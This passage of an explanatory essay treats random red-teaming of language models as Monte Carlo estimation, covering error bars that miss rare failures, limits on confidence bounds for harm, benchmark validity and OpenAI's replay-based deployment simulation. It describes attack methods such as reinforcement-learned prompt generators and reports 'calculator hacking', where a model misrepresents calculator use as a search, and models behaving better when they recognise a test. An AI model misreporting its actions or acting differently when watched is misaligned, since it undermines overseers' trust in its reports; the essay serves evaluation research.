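# Random red-teaming and rare failures: why the Monte Carlo error bar is not a bound

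## Red-teaming as random sampling

A language model is a computer program that responds to a piece of text, called the prompt, with more text. In red-teaming, developers test a model by trying to make it produce unwanted output, such as working instructions for a poison, abuse of the user, or a stranger's phone number. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the practice as structured testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. This definition is broad, and according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming, or on how to assess it.

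In one common version of red-teaming, the tester draws many prompts from a fixed source, runs each through the model, has a person or a program mark each output as acceptable or not, and reports the share of unacceptable ones. That share is a Monte Carlo estimate. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann developed the Monte Carlo method at Los Alamos in the 1940s for weapons calculations, and its users have long known how to put an error bar on the result and how that error bar can mislead.

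### The Monte Carlo estimate

Suppose someone needs the integral of a function $f$ over a region of volume $V$, and no formula gives the answer. The Monte Carlo method is to pick $N$ points $z_1, \dots, z_N$ at random in the region, evaluate $f$ at each, and multiply the average by the volume:

$$I = \int_V f(z)\,dz \;\approx\; V\bar f, \qquad \bar f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(z_i)$$

Another set of random points would give a somewhat different average. The usual measure of how different is the standard error, which comes from the scatter of the same $N$ values:

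$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar f) = \frac{s}{\sqrt N}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(z_i)-\bar f\right)^2$$

The error for the integral has an extra factor of $V$. Because of the square root, cutting the error by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many points. Weinzierl's *Introduction to Monte Carlo methods*, lectures for physics students, adds that the rate is the same in any number of dimensions. This is a large part of the method's appeal for text, because nobody could lay an evenly spaced grid over all possible prompts, but drawing a thousand at random is easy.

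GSL's *Monte Carlo Integration*, the manual chapter on the GNU Scientific Library's random-integration routines, works through an integral from the theory of random walks whose exact value is 1.393204. With 500,000 random points, the plain method gave 1.385867, with a standard error of 0.007938. The true error was 0.007337, or 0.9 standard errors, so the error estimate was reasonable in this case. The chapter still advises treating the estimate "as a guide rather than as a strict error bound", because the random points may miss important features of the function, and the estimated error will then be too small.

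### One prompt, many answers

A language model generates its output one token at a time, normally picking each token at random according to probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how much it favors the most likely tokens. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible answers, and sending the same prompt twice can produce two different ones. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request 997 times in 1,000 and give real help the other three. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found many prompts whose chance of producing a bad output was above zero but below 1%.

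Some rule has to decide which outputs are bad. The person or model that applies it is the judge, and an output that the judge counts as harmful or unwanted is a failure. Write $J(x,y)=1$ if output $y$ to prompt $x$ is a failure and $J(x,y)=0$ if it is not. The per-prompt failure probability is then

$$p(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \text{model}(x)}\left[J(x,y)=1\right]$$

Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and write it as an integral of the judge's verdict over all the model's possible outputs.

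A red-teaming test therefore samples twice, first a prompt and then an output to that prompt, and each draw adds its own noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If a tester draws $n$ prompts independently, samples $K$ outputs to each and averages all the verdicts, the variance of that average (the square of its true standard error) is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p(x)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{K}\right)$$

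The first term is the luck of which prompts came up, and the second is the luck of which outputs the model gave. Sampling more outputs per prompt shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, where $p(x)$ takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often, two outputs per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of outputs can cut it by more than two thirds. Only more prompts will do that. (Treating all $nK$ outputs as independent trials would hide this, and Miller warns against it.)

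With a single output per prompt, the two terms merge, and the test can no longer distinguish between some very different models. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. A test of 1,000 random prompts will find about ten failures in either case. The standard error will also be about 0.3 percentage points for both, since for yes-or-no verdicts $s/\sqrt N$ is nearly $\sqrt{\bar f(1-\bar f)/N}$. But a user who finds a bad prompt for the second model can get a harmful answer every time.

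### Random draws and adaptive search

Random red-teaming tests a model on prompts from a fixed source, whereas adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used both methods on the same chatbot, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, so the two are easy to compare.

For its random version, "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" had Gopher, the model behind the chatbot, continue a list that began "List of questions to ask someone". The team kept half a million distinct questions and put them to the chatbot. A smaller model that they had trained to recognise offensive language flagged 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444 failures. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points if the questions are treated as independent draws, which is slightly untrue because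 duplicates were removed.

The strongest adaptive version used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model further, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%. But the questions had mostly converged on one weak spot, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

The 3.7% and the 40% average the same verdict over different prompt distributions, meaning the probabilities with which prompts come up, so the second figure does not correct the first. Neither distribution is that of real users. Perez and colleagues take a test that finds nothing as evidence of low risk only on the distribution of tested cases. Adaptive search is useful for finding failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that much red-teaming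 works as a kind of existence proof, which turns up examples of bad behaviour without trying to estimate how common they are.

Red-teaming studies usually report the attack success rate, roughly the fraction of attacks that the judge marks as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the name is misleading because the studies generally count goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and differ in how many tries they allow per goal. One published comparison, on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an established one. The established attack was allowed one output per prompt, while the new one was allowed 392, from which an automatic scorer picked the most promising for the judge. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per output has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two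 rates estimate different quantities and the gap between them is weak evidence of which attack is better.

When Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own version on two Llama 2 models, the success rate with one output per prompt stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 outputs rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average of $p(x)$ hardly changed, but the spread of $p(x)$ across prompts did, and the success rate over 49 outputs depends on that spread as well as the average.

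### Failure rate, worst-prompt risk and aggregate risk

Since one set of outputs can support several different figures, it helps to fix which one a test is after. Let $D$ be the prompt distribution. The failure rate is the per-prompt failure probability averaged over $D$:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)]$$

An attack success rate with one output per prompt estimates this, for whatever source the prompts came from. The other two quantities concern a batch of $n$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and both definitions come from Jones and colleagues. Worst-prompt risk is the largest per-prompt failure probability in the batch:

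$$\max_{1\le i\le n} p(x_i)$$

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the $n$ prompts once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-p(x_i)\right)$$

The two imaginary models from before both have a failure rate of 1%. Over 1,000 random prompts, worst-prompt risk is 1% for the model that fails equally rarely on every prompt, and almost certainly 100% for the model that always fails on a few prompts. Their aggregate risk, averaged over the draw of the prompts, is nevertheless the same. When the prompts are independent draws from $D$, each has probability $F$ of producing a failure, however the failures are spread, so the average aggregate risk is $1-(1-F)^n$.

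The quantity that matters depends on the harm. For mild rudeness, the failure rate is probably enough. Worst-prompt risk is closer to what an attacker cares about, since an attacker can reuse or share a prompt that works. Aggregate risk suits harms where a single failure would be a disaster, and it grows with use even if the model never changes.

Take a failure rate of one in a million and a million independent prompts. The chance of at least one failure is

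$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. The expected number of failures is exactly 1, but that average is made up of a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote and put the chance at about 1, by way of the shortcut $1-(1-F)^n \approx nF$. The shortcut works only while $nF$ is small; here it returns the expected number of failures instead of the chance of having any.

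Now give the same model an ordinary test. Jones and colleagues put the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of prompts, against billions of queries a day for models in use. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so it will almost always come back clean. At a billion queries a day, the same failure rate means about a thousand failures daily. (A clean test does still support an upper limit on the failure rate, in the form of a confidence bound, though 1,000 prompts cannot push that limit anywhere near one in a million.)

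### The test as an integral

The parts of a random red-teaming test line up with the parts of the integral:

| Monte Carlo integration | Random red-teaming |
|---|---|
| The region | All prompts the source can produce, each paired with all outputs the model can give |
| A random point | One prompt and one sampled output |
| The function $f$ | The judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise |
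| The average of $f$ | The failure rate |
| A narrow spike that dominates the integral | A rare region: prompts or outputs with very small total probability that contain failures |

Text is discrete, so the integral is strictly a sum, and the volume $V$ drops out because the probabilities add up to one. Neither change affects the estimate or the formula for its standard error.

The trouble would come from the last row of the table. With yes-or-no verdicts, the function is zero except on failures, so failures contribute the whole integral, however small a part of the region they occupy. If the judge instead scores how bad an output is, a rare region can still dominate the integral. For example, a model might be mildly rude fairly often and help with a weapon once in ten million answers, and that one answer could account for most of the expected harm.

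Random red-teaming also uses the Monte Carlo error bar, computed from the same verdicts as the failure rate. If every output in the test passes, $s$ is zero and so is the standard error. Does the weakness that numerical analysts warn about also apply to language models, so that a test can give a tiny error bar just because none of its prompts or outputs landed where the failures are?

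## Why the Monte Carlo error bar is not a bound

The weakness carries over to language models. It has a simple fix when the tester is estimating a plain failure rate, but not when the tester is estimating expected harm, unless someone can say in advance how bad a single output could be.

### A spike that the points miss

Suppose a function over a region of volume 1 is smooth nearly everywhere, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It also has a spike of height 1,000,000 on one millionth of the volume, which adds $10^{-6}\times 10^{6}=1$ to the integral, bringing it to 2.

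Someone who estimates this integral with 10,000 random points will usually miss the spike, because the chance that every point lands outside it is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.01}\approx 0.99$$

In those runs all 10,000 values come from the smooth part. Their average is about 1, their scatter $s$ is about 0.5, and the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.005$. So 99% of runs give 1.000 ± 0.005, and the true value is 200 standard errors away.

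The arithmetic is correct, but $s$ measures only the scatter of the values that turned up. With the spike included, the function's standard deviation is about 1,000, which makes the true standard error about 10, or 2,000 times the one the tester sees. The caution in the GSL manual about missed features describes this case. (Samples that a tester has deliberately shifted toward failures and then reweighted have the same fault, since their error bars also come only from the points in the sample.)

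Each point that does land in the spike adds $1{,}000{,}000/10{,}000=100$ to the average:

| Points in the spike | Share of runs | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 101 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 201 | 141 |

The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over all possible runs equals the true value. About 99 runs in 100 give an estimate that is too low by 1, and the remaining run gives one that is too high by 99, so the errors cancel. The squared scatter $s^2$ is unbiased too. It is 0.25 in the 99 runs and about 100 million in the other one, which averages to the function's true variance of about a million. Unbiasedness doesn't help someone who will run the test once, because that run will probably give an estimate that is too low and an $s^2$ that is far too small.

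Repeating the run helps only a little. Ten independent runs will all miss the spike about 90% of the time, and their estimates will then agree closely. Quadrupling the number of points halves the error bar but raises the chance of a hit only from 1% to 4%. It takes about 3 million points to have a 95% chance of hitting the spike at least once, and 25 million to reduce the true standard error to 0.2, a tenth of the answer.

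Extra diagnostics can have the same problem. MCNP, a program that simulates how radiation travels through matter, also estimates the relative variance of the error bar itself, and its users look for a value below 0.10. In the spike example, this check would pass the wrong run. A run that misses the spike would score around 0.0002 (if the smooth values are roughly bell-shaped) and pass, while a run that hits it once would score close to 1 and fail.

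*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) tests a smaller version of the problem. Statistical model checking estimates how a system behaves by simulating it many times. The paper's example is a system that gives a large reward about once in 1,000 simulations, with a true mean reward of 1. The textbook 95% interval, which is the average plus or minus about two standard errors, contained the true mean only about 39% of the time when computed from 500 simulations.

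The chance that 500 simulations all miss a one-in-1,000 event is $0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$, which accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. When they all miss, every value is the same, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single wrong number.

The textbook interval is often fine, though. Budde and colleagues tested it on 44 benchmark problems, with 1,000 simulations per interval, and found that it contained the true value less than 95% of the time on ten of them. The interval is usually justified by the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples tend to follow a bell curve. But the theorem describes what happens as $N$ grows, and how large $N$ has to be depends on the function. For any fixed $N$, a function can have a spike so narrow that the interval misses the true value in 99% of runs, or 99.9%.

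### The same calculation for harm

Now let the function be the harm done by one output, with some invented costs. A minor failure, such as a rude reply, costs 1 and happens on 1% of outputs. A severe failure costs 1,000,000 and happens on one output in a million. The expected harm per output is

$$0.01\times 1 + 10^{-6}\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1.01$$

About 99% of this is tail risk, meaning the part of expected harm that comes from very improbable failures.

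A test of 10,000 random prompts, with one output each, will find about 100 minor failures and has a 99% chance of finding no severe ones. If it finds none, the estimated average harm is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.001, which is about a hundredth of the true average and a thousand standard errors below it. One test in a hundred will include a severe failure and give an estimate of roughly 100 with a standard error of roughly 100, which might well lead the team to suspect a bug.

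This may be more dangerous than a test with no failures. A clean result looks suspicious, whereas 100 minor failures give the tester a stable average and an error bar that shrinks as expected with more prompts. A larger test would measure the rate of rude replies more precisely, and for most practical sample sizes the estimate would stay near 0.010.

The estimate of harm is also nearly always too low. Harm is never negative in this example, so missing a region can only make the model look safer than it is.

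### Why a failure rate still has a valid limit

If the same tester ignored severity and estimated only the failure rate, each verdict would be 0 or 1, and a rare region of probability $q$ could add at most $q$ to the average. A region small enough for the test to miss would therefore add little to the failure rate.

Suppose all 10,000 outputs pass. The estimated standard error is zero and the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0, which is wrong for any model that ever fails. But a model with a failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would produce 10,000 passing outputs less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore report, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of 0.0003 on the failure rate, or roughly $3/n$ for $n$ passing outputs.

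That limit is a confidence bound, which means that the method used to compute it gives a correct limit in at least a stated share of repeated tests. A strict bound is a limit that the true value cannot exceed, whatever the sample. Random sampling cannot provide a strict upper bound below 1 on a failure rate. Even a model that fails on half its outputs has a $2^{-10{,}000}$ chance of passing 10,000 in a row. That chance is negligible, but a 95% confidence bound can be wrong in up to 5% of repeated tests. A laboratory that publishes such bounds for twenty models should be prepared for one of them to be wrong.

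The standard error is neither kind of bound. Deriving a bound from it requires a further argument, such as a normal approximation, and that approximation fails here.

Valid methods for yes-or-no outcomes are old. Budde and colleagues recommend one of them, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which has at least its stated confidence at every possible failure rate. But of ten model-checking tools that sample until a probability estimate reaches a chosen precision, only two used a method with a proven guarantee by default. These tools are made for professional verification, so it would be surprising if red-teaming reports did much better.

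### Why expected harm may have no upper limit

With harm, the size of a rare region no longer limits what it can contribute. Budde and colleagues give the reason in an appendix. If an event has probability $\tau$ and a loss of $v/\tau$, it adds

$$\tau\times\frac{v}{\tau}=v$$

to the expected loss, however small $\tau$ is. Making the event rarer hides it from the test without reducing its contribution.

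For this reason, no method can compute a reliable upper limit from the losses alone. Suppose a team has a rule that is supposed to turn 10,000 observed losses into a 95% upper limit on expected harm for any possible model. They apply it to a test in which every loss was zero and get a limit of 5.

A model could have just one kind of failure, with a probability of one in a million and a harm of 10 million. Its expected harm would be 10. About 99% of tests on this model would contain no failures, so the rule would give 5 and be too low about 99% of the time. A 95% limit may be too low at most 5% of the time. Replacing 5 with any other finite number doesn't help, because the failure's harm could always be larger, so the rule has to give infinity. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) uses much the same argument, also starting from a sample of zeros, to rule out useful two-sided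 intervals for a mean.

Finding some failures in the test would not help either. If we added a one-in-a-million catastrophe to whatever model produced the data, 99% of 10,000-prompt tests would give exactly the same results.

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, restate its conditions. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of distributions that the data might have come from. Every distribution in $\mathcal F$ has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution in $\mathcal F$, and any mixture of two distributions in $\mathcal F$ is also in $\mathcal F$. Write $\mu(F)$ for the mean of $F$, and let $C$ be a confidence set computed from the sample. Then

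$$\Pr_F[\mu(F)\in C]\ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for all } F\in\mathcal F \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr_F[m\in C]\ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for all } F\in\mathcal F,\ m\in\mathbb R$$

If a 95% confidence set for the mean is valid for every distribution in $\mathcal F$, it also contains any other given number at least 95% of the time, so it carries no information about the mean. To prove this for any $F$ and $m$, we can replace a tiny fraction of $F$ with values extreme enough to move the mean to $m$. Samples from the two distributions are nearly always identical, so a set that reliably contains $m$ under the new distribution must also do so under $F$.

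*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that, as a consequence, a confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution has infinite expected length when values have no upper or lower limit. The theorem also covers tests in which the data collected so far determine when sampling stops, provided it eventually does, so a tester cannot avoid the problem by collecting data until the answer looks settled.

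Strictly, losses that are never negative don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their mean can't be negative. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) nevertheless uses the theorem to argue that such losses have no useful upper confidence bound. The conclusion is right, but it follows directly from the argument about the one-in-a-million failure, which requires only that losses have no upper limit.

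The test can still give a lower limit on expected harm, because harm is never negative and so the failures it missed can't cancel out the ones it found. In the example, every failure has a harm of at least 1, so expected harm is at least as large as the failure rate, and 100 failures in 10,000 outputs support a lower limit of about 0.008. Budde and colleagues have a more general method, which sets a fraction of the largest losses to zero before averaging. For a 95% limit from 10,000 outputs, that fraction is about 1.4%, so the method would set all 100 minor failures to zero and give a lower limit of zero, which is valid but useless.

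One way to recover an upper limit is to assume something about the distribution. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals for means of possibly unbounded data, using limits on the distribution's moments (averages of powers of the values), which are needed to get around the impossibility results. Jain and colleagues mention earlier work that uses a limit on the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to the spread.

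A red-teamer would find it hard to defend such a limit from the test data. In the harm example, the true kurtosis is about 1,000,000, but a typical test, with its 100 minor failures, would give about 98. The sample understates the kurtosis for the same reason that it understates the harm.

### Capping the loss

The other way to get valid confidence bounds is to restrict the loss to a known finite range. As Jain and colleagues note, the theorem's second condition then fails, because no distribution on that range can have a mean outside it.

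Suppose everyone agrees that no output can cost more than 1,000,000. The tester has seen 10,000 outputs, none of which cost more than 1. With 95% confidence, outputs costing more than 1 have a total probability of at most about 3 in 10,000, and each costs at most 1,000,000. They therefore contribute at most

$$\frac{3}{10{,}000}\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 300$$

and everything else can add at most 1. The true expected harm is 1.01 and the test's estimate was 0.010, so a limit near 300 is valid and useless.

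A more sophisticated formula does not solve the problem. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result for averages of bounded values, gives an upper limit of about 12,200 here. An empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample's small scatter, gives about 860. Gaffke's interval, a method for bounded data analysed in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026), gives about 300 again. It coincides with the Clopper–Pearson interval for yes-or-no outcomes, so it is probably close to the best possible in this example.

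The limit is roughly three times the cap divided by the number of outputs, and the 100 minor failures hardly affect it. Raising the assumed worst case to 10 million would raise the limit to 3,000 on the same evidence. Lowering the limit to 3 with the original cap would take a million outputs with no severe failure, and the model in the example has only a 37% chance of producing such a run.

Relying on a cap can make the interval much wider in milder cases too. In one of the benchmark problems Budde and colleagues used, the goal is to estimate the average number of draws needed to complete a set of coupons. The true mean was 5.96 and the cap was about 200. With 1,000 simulations, the textbook interval was ±0.15 and the method they recommend for bounded values gave ±4.53. Both intervals reached their stated confidence on this problem, so people understandably prefer the narrower one, but only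 the wider one was guaranteed to reach it.

### Comparison with deterministic integration

Accounts of Monte Carlo integration often contrast it with deterministic methods, which evaluate the function at points fixed in advance and can have strict error bounds. Those bounds depend on knowing something about the function beforehand.

Simpson's rule, for example, fits parabolas through evenly spaced points. On an interval of length 1, its error is at most

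$$\frac{h^4}{180}\,M$$

where $h$ is the spacing and $M$ is the largest size of the function's fourth derivative, a measure of how sharply it can bend. Now put a one-dimensional version of the spike, smoothed at the edges, under a grid of 10,001 points. The spacing is $10^{-4}$ and the spike is $10^{-6}$ wide, so unless it happens to sit on a grid point, which has about a 1% chance, Simpson's rule will miss it and give 1. That is the same wrong answer as Monte Carlo, with the same probability.

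The strict bound still holds, but a smooth spike this tall and narrow has a fourth derivative above $10^{30}$, so the formula allows an error of more than 500 billion. If someone could prove that $M$ was at most 1,000, the same grid would guarantee an error below $10^{-15}$ and rule out the spike. Without a known limit on $M$, evenly spaced points do no better than random ones.

$M$ is often unknown, so programs estimate the error from the function values. An adaptive routine might compare the estimates from a coarse rule and a finer one on each part of the interval, and subdivide wherever they differ. If the spike lies between the points of both rules, the estimates match and the routine stops. Rerunning it with the same settings will miss the spike again, whereas a fresh random sample has another 1% chance of hitting it. A grid of just over a million points is certain to hit a spike $10^{-6}$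 wide, unlike a random sample of the same size, but you would have to know the width to know that the grid was fine enough.

There is a strict bound for many dimensions as well, called the Koksma–Hlawka inequality. Jain and colleagues give it as

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le D_n^*\times V_{\mathrm{HK}}(f)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimate, $\mu$ is the true integral, $D_n^*$ measures how unevenly the $n$ points fill the region, and $V_{\mathrm{HK}}(f)$ measures how much the function varies. The bound does not involve probability. But $D_n^*$ generally takes a lot of computation to find, and $V_{\mathrm{HK}}(f)$ is usually far harder to find than the integral itself.

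The inequality is even less useful for a judge's yes-or-no verdict, which jumps between 0 and 1. In two or more dimensions, such jumps usually make $V_{\mathrm{HK}}(f)$ infinite unless their edges line up with the axes. The inequality then gives no finite bound on the error.

Prompts don't have built-in axes or derivatives, so a comparable strict bound for a language model would need some measure of distance between prompts and a proven limit on how much the per-prompt failure probability can change over a given distance. A useful limit seems hard to prove, because a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another.

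## Choosing which prompts to sample and what to count as a failure

A confidence bound on a failure rate holds only for the source of the test prompts and the judge that scored the outputs. A bound of 0.0003 might be correct for homework questions but not apply to a medical helpline. The tester has to choose the prompts and the judge first, because a larger sample won't correct a bad choice of either.

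*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in deployment from its behaviour in a test. A confidence bound deals only with the first, statistical sufficiency, which means that the sample is large enough to distinguish a real effect from noise. The second, distributional validity, means that the test prompts represent the prompts the model will meet in deployment. The third, structural generalization, means that a pass reflects some general property of the model, so that it would also pass if someone reworded the requests.

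### Test prompts and deployment prompts

Let $Q$ be the prompt distribution of the test and $P$ that of deployment. A clean test on prompts from $Q$ gives an upper limit on the failure rate under $Q$ but, as Kaur points out, not under $P$ unless a further assumption links the two distributions.

Suppose a model fails on every prompt in Welsh and on nothing else. If one test prompt in a million is in Welsh, a test of 10,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no failures. If a Welsh school then adopts the model and 95% of its pupils' prompts are in Welsh, the failure rate there will be 95%.

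One assumption that would be enough is a limit $c$ on how much likelier any prompt is in deployment than in the test. If $P(x)\le c\,Q(x)$ for every prompt $x$, then

$$F_P=\sum_x P(x)\,p(x)\;\le\; c\sum_x Q(x)\,p(x)=c\,F_Q$$

With $c=50$, a limit of 0.0003 for the test becomes a limit of 0.015 for deployment. But we usually can't calculate $c$, because we would need to know the probability of every prompt under both distributions. If users can send even one prompt that the test could never have drawn, $c$ is infinite, as it always is when the test draws from a fixed list of a few hundred prompts.

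### Benchmarks and generated prompts

Many tests use such a list anyway, and two popular ones are AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench, with 400. Kaur compared both with 9,089 real user queries, using two standard measures of textual similarity. Prompts within each benchmark scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to each other, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the user queries. Some gap is expected, because any list on a single theme will resemble itself more than it resembles general conversation. The comparison between the two benchmarks is stronger evidence. They were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so they don't seem to sample a shared population of harmful requests either.

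Some benchmark prompts are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. The study that introduced the prompts had reported an attack success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models.

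Prompts from a red team or an attacker model have the same problem. An attacker model assigns a probability to each prompt it writes, but nobody knows how often a user would send that prompt. The attacker model's success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the failure rate in deployment.

OpenAI has published figures that show both. For each new model it reports results on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that drew bad behaviour from earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set these results beside the rates that OpenAI later measured in production. For GPT-5.4 they include:

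| Kind of failure | Challenging Prompts | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

The failure rate for sexual content was about 60 times higher in the test than in production. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test found no failures, while production had 11 per 100,000 replies. The test could also get the direction of change wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the Challenging Prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in production.

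A fixed list of prompts is still useful for checking whether a known weakness has come back. Evaluators should report the failure rate on that list without implying that users will see the same rate.

### Replaying recorded conversations

For ordinary use, we want to estimate the failure rate, and the natural source of prompts is a random sample of what users send. Because a new model has no users yet, OpenAI uses conversations with the previous model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method, which the company calls deployment simulation.

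OpenAI takes recent conversations, strips out identifying details, deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Everything before the reply, called the prefix, stays the same. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and graders (called judges here) count the known kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same judges on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

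The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in production was 35.2.

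Calculator hacking was also the method's only discovery. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. The audit detected it in simulated conversations and would have caught it before release, but OpenAI did this analysis only after GPT-5.1 was out. Detecting one fairly common behaviour is also weak evidence that the audit would catch others.

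How much better is this than simpler forecasts? Among the disallowed-content categories whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases out of 13, against 7 for the Challenging Prompts. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would simply repeat its predecessor's rates was harder to beat. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and slightly worse on average. (OpenAI revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the production results.)

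The prompts were not the main source of the large errors. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched production, but for the worst categories they didn't. The replay apparently differed from the real service in other ways, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for using slightly old prompts, at least between models as similar as these.

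OpenAI puts the smallest rate the method can measure at 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would appear once, on average, in a sample of 200,000, which is about what the company drew from three of the four models. The limit for new kinds of misbehaviour is higher. With 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the team could rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about 3 in 100,000, and only by assuming that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

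The sample from Williams and colleagues also excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, access through OpenAI's API, and everyone who had opted out of sharing data. Someone planning to misuse the model might well prefer to use it in one of these ways.

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

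Outsiders can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. OpenAI had expected the volunteers' chats to under-represent sensitive uses. OpenAI now uses the method routinely, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts from replayed internal coding sessions.

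### Attackers

Determined attackers change their prompts after a refusal, so no fixed distribution describes the prompts they use. For these attackers, the quantity to estimate is either worst-prompt risk, which is the highest failure probability among all the prompts they could find, or the chance that they succeed within a stated number of tries. A random sample may well miss the worst prompt.

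Records of real attacks would help, but Kaur knows of no large public collection and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. A tester can instead sample whole attacks. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each chosen in response to the last answer, as one trial. Repeating this from scratch with other experts gives a success rate per attack, which is a valid average over attackers like those the tester hired, though a more skilled attacker could do better.

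### Deciding what counts as a failure

Researchers also have to decide what the judge should count as a failure, and they often don't define this themselves. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

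Judges can differ because they use different criteria. If a model answers a request for fake news with an absurd headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, a judge that looks for refusal phrases will count this as a failure because the model complied, but a person considering whether the output could hurt anyone probably won't. Even using the same set of scores from one judge, on a scale of 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a failure rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

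### How the judge's errors change the rate

Once the tester has fixed a definition, the judge will still make mistakes. Its sensitivity $S$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate $\epsilon$ is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If $F$ is the true failure rate, the observed rate is

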